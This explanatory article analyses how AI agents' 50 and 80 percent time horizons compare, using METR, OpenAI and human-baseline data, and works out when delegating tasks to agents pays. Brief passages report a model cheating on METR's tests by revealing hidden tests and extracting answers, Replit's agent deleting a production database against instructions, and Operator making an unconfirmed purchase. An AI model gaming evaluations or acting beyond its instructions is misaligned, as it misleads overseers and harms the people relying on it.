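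The pairs for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR, as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, when GPT-5 came out. Kwa and colleagues give a different estimate for o3, 110 minutes. According to tdo, xAI's Grok 4 had held the record at 50 percent until then, with 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the record at 80 percent, with 20 minutes, so Grok 4's ratio must have been above 5.5. A trend through the record holders can therefore compare different models at 50 and 80 percent.

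Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was more than double GPT-5's, but its 80 percent horizon was only two minutes longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that Opus 4.5 "mainly shines on longer tasks". But the upper limit for its 50 percent horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data, so the ratio between its two horizons is also uncertain.

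The last row gives only a minimum. Mythos Preview would need a 50 percent horizon of about 32 hours to match Opus 4.6's ratio, and TH1.1 has no task that long. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The ratio may have halved between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, stayed the same or risen further.

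### Ten models on one suite

Zhao's fits to the TH1.1 data allow a cleaner comparison, because they apply one method to ten leading models on one suite. Zhao reports each model's 50 percent horizon and 1/β. The slopes, ratios and 80 percent horizons in this table follow from those two numbers:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Slope β | Ratio | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 3 h 8 min | 0.90 | 4.6 | 41 min |
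| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 40 min | 0.87 | 4.9 | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1 h 40 min | 0.95 | 4.3 | 23 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 h 1 min | 0.79 | 5.7 | 42 min |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 h 38 min | 1.01 | 4.0 | 55 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 5 h 36 min | 0.87 | 5.0 | 1 h 8 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 54 min | 0.80 | 5.6 | 52 min |
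| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 17 h 9 min | 0.67 | 8.0 | 2 h 9 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 7 h 45 min | 0.69 | 7.4 | 1 h 3 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 4 min | 0.61 | 9.8 | 1 h 8 min |

For the seven models released up to November 2025, the ratio varies between 4.0 and 5.7 with no clear trend. Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months after o3, has the lowest ratio. The three newest models have the three highest ratios, which would have a 1 in 120 chance of happening if the ratio were unrelated to release date.

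All of the apparent widening comes from the last three models. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the first seven models' horizons by release date gives a doubling time of about 200 days at 50 percent and 205 days at 80 percent, so the two horizons grew at about the same pace up to November 2025. With all ten models, the doubling times are about 125 and 185 days. So few models over ten months are not enough to establish a growth rate.

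These are Zhao's fits, not METR's official ones, and they use only tasks that a model attempted at least twice and leave out runs with fatal errors. Zhao's result is close to METR's for Opus 4.6 but not for GPT-5.2. Lee describes METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 as twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which would put GPT-5.2 at about six hours rather than Zhao's 17. The disagreement is also large for Opus 4.5 on TH1.0, where Zhao's fit gives a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 12 minutes and a ratio of 4.0, while METR had published 4 hours 49 minutes and a ratio of 10.7. The regularization error in METR's old fits inflated its ratios, but METR describes the effect on the curves as slight, so the error probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

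Four models appear in both of Zhao's sets of fits, so they show what changing the suite does:

| Model | Ratio on TH1.0 | Ratio on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4.8 | 5.0 |

All four ratios rose, although the models stayed the same. GPT-5's rose by almost two thirds. Comparing a 2025 ratio from TH1.0 with a 2026 ratio from TH1.1 therefore exaggerates any widening.

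### Doubling times since 2024

Two widely quoted growth rates also seem to show the gap widening. In January 2026, METR estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, AISI estimated that METR's 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.2 months, or about 128 days, since late 2024. If both rates were right and continued, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon would grow by a factor of 2.4 each year, rising from four to nearly ten in the first year.

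The two estimates cover different periods, however. When METR measured the trend from 2023 instead of 2024, its doubling time at 50 percent was 131 days, or 4.3 months, almost the same as AISI's figure for 80 percent. Moving the start by a year therefore changes the doubling time about as much as the apparent difference between the two thresholds.

The January estimate came before METR corrected its fitting error, but the correction cut the newest horizons by at most 20 percent, which would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days only to about 93. METR also added several models between January and May, and when horizons are growing this fast, a few new models can change a recent trend considerably.

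A fair comparison would fit trends for both thresholds to the same models over the same period. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI coding agents, does this by fitting straight lines to the logarithms of both horizons, once for models since 2023 and once for models since 2019. It leaves out any model whose 50 percent horizon exceeds METR's 16-hour limit.

That rule protects the 50 percent trend but could bias the 80 percent one. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon of about three hours is well within the range of METR's tasks and twice the previous record of about 1.5 hours. Excluding the model because of its 50 percent horizon removes the largest recent gain at 80 percent, which makes the ratio look more likely to widen. The paper's error bands don't account for this problem because they come from resampling the models, so they reflect which models are in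 the fit but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks.

### After Mythos Preview

Results from METR's suite don't clearly show whether the gap is narrowing for later models. In early September 2026, the last entry in the update log on METR's tracker page was for Mythos Preview, dated 8 May. The page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR says there that it has limited capacity and publishes a horizon only once it has an estimate it is confident in.

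METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on TH1.1 and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated 50 percent horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated such runs, and METR didn't regard any of these values as a reliable measure.

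For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) instead ran capability tests on five tasks to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another involved judging conceptual arguments. The results can help answer that question, but five tasks are far too few to fit a success curve with a meaningful slope.

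METR's November update includes longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in its title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". To show a trend in the ratio between the two horizons, METR would also have to run older models on the new tasks. Otherwise, a change in the task suite could again be mistaken for a change in the models.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence from outside METR's suite. It estimates how often agents complete the company's internal research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

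Two ranges are enough for a rough slope. The second range is twice as long as the first, so the slope is the number of times the odds of success halve between them. In March the odds were 0.30 and 0.15, a slope of 1.0. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, a slope of 0.66:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | about 51 minutes | about 13 minutes | 4 |
| October 2026 | about 2 hours 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 8 |

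On this calculation, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam similarly finds that the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can score, and so miss the messiness of real work.

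However, the ratio of 8 is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. It would be about 5 if the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32 percent instead of 35. The 80 percent horizons are also far below the shortest task in either range, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Success also varies greatly by type of work. OpenAI puts the agents' success rate at 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of tasks between March and October could have changed the slope even if the agents stayed the same.

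### Widening, or an effect of the suite?

The three newest models in Zhao's table have the three longest 50 percent horizons, all above seven hours. Models at that level fail few tasks in METR's suite, and several known errors in the fit grow with a model's ability.

Errors in the human times are the clearest example. They shorten 80 percent horizons for all models but, according to METR's March note, lengthen 50 percent horizons substantially only for Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. They therefore inflate the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon more for newer models, which would make the gap seem to widen even if it hadn't.

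Failures on easy tasks have a similar effect. With a slope of 0.86, a model with a one-hour horizon should fail about 11 percent of five-minute tasks, and a model with a 12-hour horizon should fail 1.4 percent. Suppose both actually fail 5 percent, perhaps because some of those tasks are harder than they look. The weaker model then does better than its curve predicts, which raises its fitted slope, while the stronger model does worse, which lowers its slope. The fitted ratio would therefore be larger for the stronger model, even though both are equally dependable on five-minute tasks.

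Correcting for such problems lowers Opus 4.6's ratio from ten to about five or six, close to the ratios of models from 2025. Nguyen and Fithian base their chart of time horizons on a slope shared by all models, which keeps the ratio constant. The method's success in predicting new results doesn't prove that the ratio has stayed constant, because most of the models used to test the method are older, and a real change in the newest three would have had little effect on the result.

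Part of the widening may be real. It appears in models from two companies and, less certainly, in OpenAI's internal data. The Princeton researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly, although their index measures something different from an 80 percent horizon. Companies may also have improved their models mainly on long, difficult tasks, where there was more room for improvement than on short ones.

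Evidence of narrowing is scarcer. Gulyas's stepped curves give much lower ratios for models from 2025 than for those from late 2024, mostly because the 80 percent horizon had by then crossed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can cross that stretch only once, so the drop is weak evidence about later models.

A constant ratio of about five is therefore still the most reasonable assumption, though the data are also compatible with a moderate widening since late 2025. TH1.1 can't determine which is right, because it has too few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models' 50 percent horizons precisely.

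### How long the 80 percent horizon takes to catch up

The delay depends on the growth rate as well as the ratio. To reach the current 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon has to double log₂(ratio) times, so

delay = log₂(ratio) × doubling time of the 80 percent horizon

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a ratio of 3.9 and a doubling time of seven months, the delay was about 14 months. These are the delays for other values:

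| Doubling time | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 16 months | 23 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 9 months | 13 months |

If the 80 percent horizon now doubles about every four months, as AISI's estimate implies, the delay is between 9 and 14 months for ratios from 5 to just over 10. It is longer than in early 2025 only if the ratio is above 11. Faster growth can therefore shorten the wait for reliable agents even if the ratio stays the same or rises.

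That conclusion depends on how fast the 80 percent horizon grows. The ten models in Zhao's table suggest a doubling time closer to six months. At that rate, a ratio of ten means a delay of 20 months, half a year longer than in 2025.

In a few cases, the 80 percent horizon has already reached a length that the 50 percent horizon reached earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour in February 2025. By Zhao's fits, the 80 percent horizon reached an hour nine months later, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In METR's published pairs above, it reached an hour a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Opus 4.6.

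The second case is a horizon of about three hours. GPT-5 had passed that length at 50 percent in August 2025 according to METR's TH1.1 figures, and o3 had done so in April according to Zhao's fit. METR published Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so the delay between the two horizons is 9 or 13 months, depending on whose figures are used. The true delay may be somewhat shorter, since METR can take weeks or longer to publish a result after it starts testing a model.

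## How reliable are people on the same tasks?

The professionals who attempted METR's tasks reached 80 percent success only on short ones. METR's method gives them a 50 percent time horizon of about an hour and a half and an 80 percent horizon of about eight minutes, both shorter than GPT-5's. The human figures probably understate what professionals can do, because METR was collecting completion times, not success rates, and its payment scheme encouraged people to abandon hard tasks.

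### Success rates by task length

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95 percent) at the single-step tasks and 286 of 558 attempts (51 percent) at the longer tasks. An appendix gives about 460 attempts at the longer tasks instead of 558, which would make the success rate 62 percent. On the longest tasks, the success rate was often below 50 percent.

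METR also fitted a success curve to the human attempts. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, the curve crosses 50 percent at 98 minutes and falls to 22 percent at 16 hours. Its slope is therefore about 0.55, and its horizon ratio is about 12.5. The table compares it with the curves implied by METR's original TH1.0 figures for two agents:

| Human time of the task | People | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
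|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% | 94% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 66% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 39% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 17% | 33% |

### Why people failed

METR gave contractors bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this gave people a reason to guess quickly, or to give up early and move on to a more promising task. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or were interrupted. METR treats the human success rates as less important mainly because AI models don't fail for reasons like these.

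Time limits alone don't explain a horizon ratio of 12.5. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human horizon of about eight hours. A task's human time is a typical time for success, so someone given exactly that long should succeed on about half of attempts. By METR's March estimate, 80 percent of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true time. If running out of time were the only cause of failure, people with eight hours would complete 80 percent of tasks that take just under four hours. With a 50 percent horizon of about eight hours, their horizon ratio would be about 2.

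METR's choice of tasks and pass marks also affected human success rates. It wrote 71 single-step tasks and dropped the five that more than one person failed, which raised the success rate for the set. On the eight-hour machine learning research tasks, the pass mark is the average human score, so a typical person passes about half the time.

Another reason is that most contractors were new to the work. For one issue in METR's own code, a maintainer produced an acceptable fix in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it and submitted a fix that still needed changes.

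Finally, the human curve combines many people, whereas each agent has its own curve. Suppose half the contractors have a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and the other half have one of 20 minutes, all with a slope of 1. Each person's 50 percent horizon is then 4 times their 80 percent horizon. The combined curve has a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes, a ratio of about 8. A mix of strong and weak workers therefore produces a shallower curve than any one worker's, even if nobody is erratic. METR can't check how consistent each person is by having them repeat a task, because they would remember it.

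### Human time counts only successes

METR also excludes failed attempts from its human times. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and two others give up after three hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours. Survival analysis would instead treat each failure as evidence that the task takes that person more than three hours, which puts the median of the five times between three and four hours. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) confirms that counting failures this way would increase the estimated task lengths.

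In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein agrees that a qualified person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but he thinks METR would need more people per task to use that evidence well. The host, Daniel Filan, points out that times from successful attempts don't reflect how many people can do a task. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and a simple differential equation may take no longer for someone who knows the method, though far fewer people can solve it. Rein replies that METR wants to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires, because models can answer olympiad questions that very few people can, yet still fail at much more ordinary jobs.

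METR adjusts for human failures on some other benchmarks. In its July 2025 comparison, METR divided task times on OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, by the human success rate of 72.36 percent. This lengthens each task time by 38 percent, as if people who failed had to start again. METR didn't adjust times on its own suite, because many of the failures there had causes that don't apply to models.

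On METR's suite, the same adjustment would widen the gap between an agent's 50 and 80 percent horizons. An agent might have horizons of four hours at 50 percent and one hour at 80 percent. Dividing by the human success rates in the table above would raise them to about 10 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 45 minutes, increasing their ratio from 4 to 6. This correction is probably too large, because the human success rates are too low.

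### A shallow curve isn't a sign of a poor worker

Hamilton's Weibull fit, which lets the risk of failure change during a task, also gives people a shallower curve than it gives any leading agent. Ord reports a κ of about 0.37 for people, compared with about 0.6 for most agents. At face value, this means people's 50 percent horizon is about 21 times their 80 percent horizon. The logistic curve gives a ratio of 12.5, so the figure depends heavily on the type of curve.

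Ord points out that a lower κ isn't better or worse in itself. If a person and an agent both had a 50 percent horizon of four hours, their success rates would be:

| Human time of the task | Person, κ = 0.37 | Agent, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 31% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 20% | 6% |

The agent is the better choice for an hour's work, but the person is three times as likely to complete the 40-hour task. An employer who compared only their horizon ratios would reject the person even for the longer task.

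The low κ might mean that people recover well from mistakes, so those who get through the start of a task seldom fail later. But a mix of tasks and people could produce the same curve, so the low κ isn't evidence that individuals work this way.

### Measuring agents against people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining an agent's horizon by comparison with people instead of by a fixed threshold such as 50 or 80 percent. The horizon would be the task length up to which the agent succeeds more often than people do, which is where their fitted success curves cross. GPT-5, for example, outperforms METR's contractors on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, twice its 50 percent horizon.

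The author's main argument is that nobody has shown that people can meet a fixed threshold on very long tasks. METR's human curve predicts a success rate of about 3 percent on one-month tasks, so requiring 50 percent from an AI would hold it to a much higher standard than people are predicted to meet. (The 3 percent fits a month counted round the clock. For METR's month of 167 working hours, the curve gives about 7 percent.) Very long tasks might resemble difficult mathematical proofs more than a long series of routine jobs.

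By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50 percent horizons over the same period. If both trends continued, agents would reach a one-month horizon in December 2026 by this measure and in November 2030 by METR's. The author also fitted a curve that can reach infinity at a finite date. Under this curve, agents would outperform METR's contractors at every task length by September 2026, or by April 2027 if people could complete 80 percent of 16-hour tasks.

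METR then published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon relative to people rose from 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The author warned against taking this number literally, because small errors change it greatly when the two curves have nearly the same slope.

### Why the crossing point is unstable

On METR's logistic curves, an agent and people have equal odds of success at the task length

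t = h_a × (h_a / h_p)^(β_p / (β_a − β_p))

where h_a and β_a are the agent's 50 percent horizon and slope, and h_p and β_p are those of people. The exponent has the difference between the slopes in its denominator, so it becomes enormous when the curves are nearly parallel. For GPT-5 the exponent is about 2. For Opus 4.5, with a slope of 0.58 against 0.55 for people, it is about 18.

The table keeps Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and changes only its slope:

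| Slope of the agent's curve | Task length where the curves cross |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 37 hours |
| 0.65 | 77 days |
| 0.60 | 81 years |
| 0.58 | 220,000 years |
| 0.57 | 4.5 billion years |
| 0.55 | never |

(Days and years are counted round the clock. The post's 444 billion minutes comes from unrounded slopes.)

METR can't measure a slope to within 0.01. Zhao's steeper fit to the TH1.0 data puts Opus 4.5's crossing point at just over three hours.

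The crossing point depends just as much on the human curve. If people had the eight-hour horizon that Kwa and colleagues would have expected, and the slope stayed the same, the curves would cross at under two seconds and people would do better than Opus 4.5 on practically every task.

The post tests a stronger human baseline by raising people's success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22 to 50 percent. This cuts Opus 4.5's horizon from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4. But people's success rate on one-minute tasks stays at about 92 percent, so the human curve becomes even shallower. These stronger workers would have a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only 22 minutes, which isn't believable for motivated professionals.

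An agent can also get a longer horizon by failing more short tasks. In the table above, lowering the slope from 0.84 to 0.58 extends the horizon from 37 hours to 220,000 years but cuts the success rate on five-minute tasks from 97 to 91 percent. The author acknowledges that Opus 4.5's huge figure came mostly from its shallower slope, and that the model was somewhat less reliable than earlier ones on short tasks.

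A commenter on the post suspected that Opus 4.5's long horizon was caused by surprising failures on much shorter tasks. METR later found this effect with Opus 4.6. The commenter also listed the horizon ratios of OpenAI's models and found no consistent trend towards the human slope. The author replied that the trend was statistically significant for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, but became significant across all companies only with Opus 4.5. They added that catching up with METR's contractors doesn't make Claude better than properly motivated software engineers.

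The slope matters much less when comparing success rates at a task length within METR's suite. On four-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeds 53 or 54 percent of the time with either slope, compared with 38 percent for the contractors. The comparison still depends on the quality of the human data. People with an eight-hour horizon would succeed on about 59 percent of four-hour tasks, more than Opus 4.5.

Better human data would take a lot of work to collect. According to a reply to another LessWrong post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, the existing, incomplete set of human attempts took several researcher-years, and the difficulty of creating tasks and timing people on them will probably grow exponentially with task length. Most tasks that take people more than 16 hours aren't fully self-contained, so human success rates on an artificial version might not reflect how well people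 do the real work.

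## When does delegating work need reliability rather than occasional success?

Delegated work needs a reliable agent when failures take a lot of work to find or do a lot of damage if missed. If someone can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, and a bad one does no damage, an agent that fails half the time can still save money.

### A cost rule

Take a four-hour task that would cost $400 in human labour. An agent run costs $20. Somebody checks the result, and if it is wrong, a person does the task from scratch. With a success rate of p, the average cost of delegating is

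cost = run + check + (1 − p) × human labour

If the check costs $50, delegation costs $270 at 50 percent success and $150 at 80 percent, both well below the $400 cost of human labour. If the check takes three hours and costs $300, delegation costs $520 at 50 percent success and only breaks even at 80 percent. The break-even success rate is the combined cost of the run and the check divided by the cost of human labour, which is 17.5 percent with the $50 check and 80 percent with the $300 check.

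If nobody checks the work, errors reach whoever uses it. If each error costs $5,000, the average cost is $20 + (1 − p) × $5,000, where p is the agent's success rate. This equals $400 when p is about 92 percent. If each error costs $50,000, the agent has to succeed more than 99 percent of the time to keep the average at $400, and nobody can yet measure a horizon at that level.

The last column of this table gives the longest task worth delegating to the invented agent with a 50 percent horizon of four hours and β = 1, if every cost grows in proportion to the task's human time:

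| Arrangement | Cost at 50% | Cost at 80% | Break-even success rate | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 check | $270 | $150 | 17.5% | 19 hours |
| $300 check | $520 | $400 | 80% | 1 hour |
| No check, $5,000 per error | $2,520 | $1,020 | 92% | 20 minutes |

The agent is the same in every row, but its 80 percent horizon is the right limit only in the second row, where the costs happen to put the break-even rate at 80 percent.

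People make mistakes too, which lowers the success rate an agent needs. If a person would make a $5,000 error on one task in 20, doing the work by hand costs an average of $650 per task, and the agent's break-even success rate without checks drops from 92 to 87 percent.

It also matters who would otherwise do the work, since the maintainers of METR's code were 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. At $100 an hour, a maintainer that much faster would finish the "four-hour" task for between $22 and $80. The run and the cheap check already cost $70, so the agent would need a success rate of at least 87.5 percent, and for the faster maintainers delegation wouldn't pay even if it never failed. (A maintainer might also check the work faster, which would help the agent's case.)

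### Checks that miss errors or come too late

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, according to OpenAI's researchers, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction. A check may therefore miss some failures, whereas the rule so far assumes that it catches them all.

Suppose the $50 check misses one failure in ten, and each miss costs $5,000. The average failure then costs $860 instead of $400. Delegating at 50 percent success costs $500, more than doing the task by hand, and the break-even success rate rises from 17.5 to 62 percent. Even with a fairly good check, whether delegation saves money can depend heavily on the agent's reliability.

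An agent can do damage before anyone reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database in July 2025, despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. In another case, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a delivery without asking him to confirm the purchase. For tasks like these, people have to check the agent's actions before they take effect, for example by having it work on a copy of the database or wait for approval before it pays.

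Rabanser and colleagues therefore distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews an agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is final. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. The cost rule supports this distinction, but the success rate it requires depends on the cost of an error. A rate of 90 percent is slightly too low when each error costs $5,000, while 62 percent is enough when each costs $1,000.

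It matters in their example that the agent fails unpredictably. If an agent always solves the same eight tasks out of ten, a user who has learned which eight can skip the checks and give the other two to a person, for a total of 8 × $20 + 2 × $400 = $960. If the agent fails a random two in ten, every task needs a $50 check, and the total is 10 × ($20 + $50) + 2 × $400 = $1,500.

### Chains of steps

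If a job requires ten independent steps and an agent has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each, it completes the whole job 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). At 50 percent per step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. To complete the job 80 percent of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 97.8 percent of the time. Ord notes that useful work may need success rates of 80, 99 or even 99.9999 percent, and long chains of steps are one reason.

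Checking between steps can make a long job much cheaper to delegate. Suppose each of the ten steps is a four-hour task like the one above, so the whole job would cost $4,000 by hand. If somebody checks every step for $50 and a person redoes the failures, the job costs $1,500 on average. If the agent instead does all ten steps before a single $500 check, and a failure means starting again by hand, the average cost is about $4,270. Both approaches spend $500 on checking, so the saving comes from catching each error when only four hours of work have to be redone.

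Steps often aren't independent. If all ten steps are the same kind of work, which the agent either can or can't do, its chance of finishing them all could be as high as 80 percent. Agents may also notice an early mistake and fix it.

For the same reasons, the success curve is a better guide to a single ten-hour task than the 11 percent figure. The curve comes from tasks that already contain many steps, and it gives the invented agent a 29 percent chance of success at ten hours. The 11 percent is the chance that the agent completes ten separate one-hour tasks, with an 80 percent chance of success on each. It applies when separate pieces of work must all come out right, such as ten changes to a system that a company releases together.

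### When retries help

If an agent fails, its user can run it again. This works well only if the failures vary between runs and someone or something can recognise a success.

The first condition often doesn't hold, because agents tend to fail the same tasks each time. The next table compares an agent that has a 50 percent chance of success on every run of every task with one that follows the earlier GPT-5 pattern (a third of tasks always solved, a third never solved, and a third solved half the time). Both succeed on 50 percent of first attempts. If every attempt fails, a person does the task for $400.

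| Attempts allowed | Coin flips, $50 check | GPT-5 pattern, $50 check | Coin flips, free check | GPT-5 pattern, free check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $270 | $270 | $220 | $220 |
| 2 | $205 | $272 | $130 | $197 |
| 3 | $173 | $284 | $85 | $188 |

With the GPT-5 pattern and a $50 check, a second attempt costs slightly more than it saves. A retry has the same break-even rate as a first attempt, 17.5 percent here, but its chance of success has to be measured among tasks the agent has already failed. That chance is still 50 percent for the coin-flip agent, but it drops to about 17 percent for the GPT-5 pattern, where a failed task is probably one the agent can't do. Changing the instructions or switching to a different model may help more than running the same agent again.

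If the check is imperfect, retrying is riskiest on the tasks the agent fails most often, which are also the ones where retrying seems most necessary. Suppose an automatic test accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong ones. If the agent succeeds 10 percent of the time, the test accepts 10 correct results and 9 wrong ones in every 100 runs, so someone who retries until the test passes will end up with a wrong result 47 percent of the time. At a 50 percent success rate, that falls to about 9 percent.

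Agents aren't yet good at doing this check themselves. Princeton's tracker reports that agents' stated confidence has come closer to their actual success rates, but that they haven't got better at distinguishing the tasks they solve from the ones they don't, and on some benchmarks have got worse.

An online calculator, *The Half-Life Tax*, shows how much retries could extend the length of tasks an agent can handle under favourable assumptions. Its defaults are that an attempt costs $17.60 for each hour the task would take a person, a person costs $150 an hour, and the agent has a 50 percent horizon of five hours with a constant risk of failure. The cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. The agent is therefore cheaper than a person on tasks of up to about 15.5 hours, although at that length it succeeds only 12 percent of the time and would need eight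 or nine attempts on average. If the risk of failure falls during a task, following a Weibull curve with κ = 0.7, the agent is cheaper on tasks of up to about 25 hours.

These defaults leave out human review, though the calculator has a setting for it and a warning that it could become the main constraint. If reviewing each attempt takes a tenth as long as a person would need to do the task, the limit drops from 15.5 hours to 11. If reviewing takes half as long as doing the task, the limit is 3.5 hours, which is shorter than the agent's 50 percent horizon.

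The formula also assumes that each retry is independent and has the same chance of success. If an agent followed the GPT-5 pattern and retried until it succeeded, it would never stop on a third of the tasks. The limits of 15.5 and 25 hours are therefore best cases.

### Where one success is enough

Formal mathematics comes close to meeting both conditions for retries. A program can check a proof written in a formal language and accept it only if every step follows, so nobody has to read the failed attempts. If 2 percent of runs at $20 each produced a valid proof, and the runs varied enough, a proof would cost $1,000 on average. An 80 percent horizon matters little to someone working this way. The remaining risk is that the theorem as written isn't the one intended, which a person still has to check because the program confirms only that the proof establishes what was written.

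Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* lists chess, Go, formal mathematics and parts of programming as highly verifiable fields. He argues that AI learns fastest in these fields because software can generate unlimited practice and grade it almost perfectly. If so, agents may become most reliable in the fields where users need reliability least, since the results are easy to check.

Occasional success is also enough when the goal is to find a single good result. One counterexample refutes a conjecture, however many failed searches came before it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that variety is an advantage in brainstorming, so an agent that produced the same ideas every time would be a poor tool.

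A low success rate may also matter to people assessing dangers. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A company wouldn't hand routine work to an agent with that record unless its work were easy to check. But an attacker needs only one success, and can usually tell when an attack has worked. If each attempt independently had a 30 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 83 percent in five attempts and 97 percent in ten.

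Ten runs give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. Attempts on a real network also aren't independent, since a failed attempt may alert the defenders, or the next one may run into the same obstacle. But defenders who required 80 percent success before counting the model as capable would wrongly conclude that it can't complete the attack.

Rare accidents also become likely over enough runs. If an agent takes a destructive action in one run out of 1,000 on average, an organisation that makes 1,000 independent runs has a 63 percent chance of at least one. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

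### Evidence from delegated work

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that when people gave agents real work over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

An agent that needs help with a task can still complete it, and the help can be cheap. For example, an agent might complete 40 percent of four-hour tasks unaided and another 35 percent with half an hour of a person's help, worth $50. With a $50 check, delegation would cost about $188 per task, compared with $310 if the person redid every task that needed help. Unaided success rates therefore understate an agent's value to someone who is available to steer it, but they are the right measure for someone who wants to leave it alone.

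OpenAI's September chart showed that agents succeeded without help 86 percent of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. From that chart, Naam estimated an 80 percent horizon of roughly 15 minutes for unaided work in the first seven months of the year. In November, using newer data, he estimated 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

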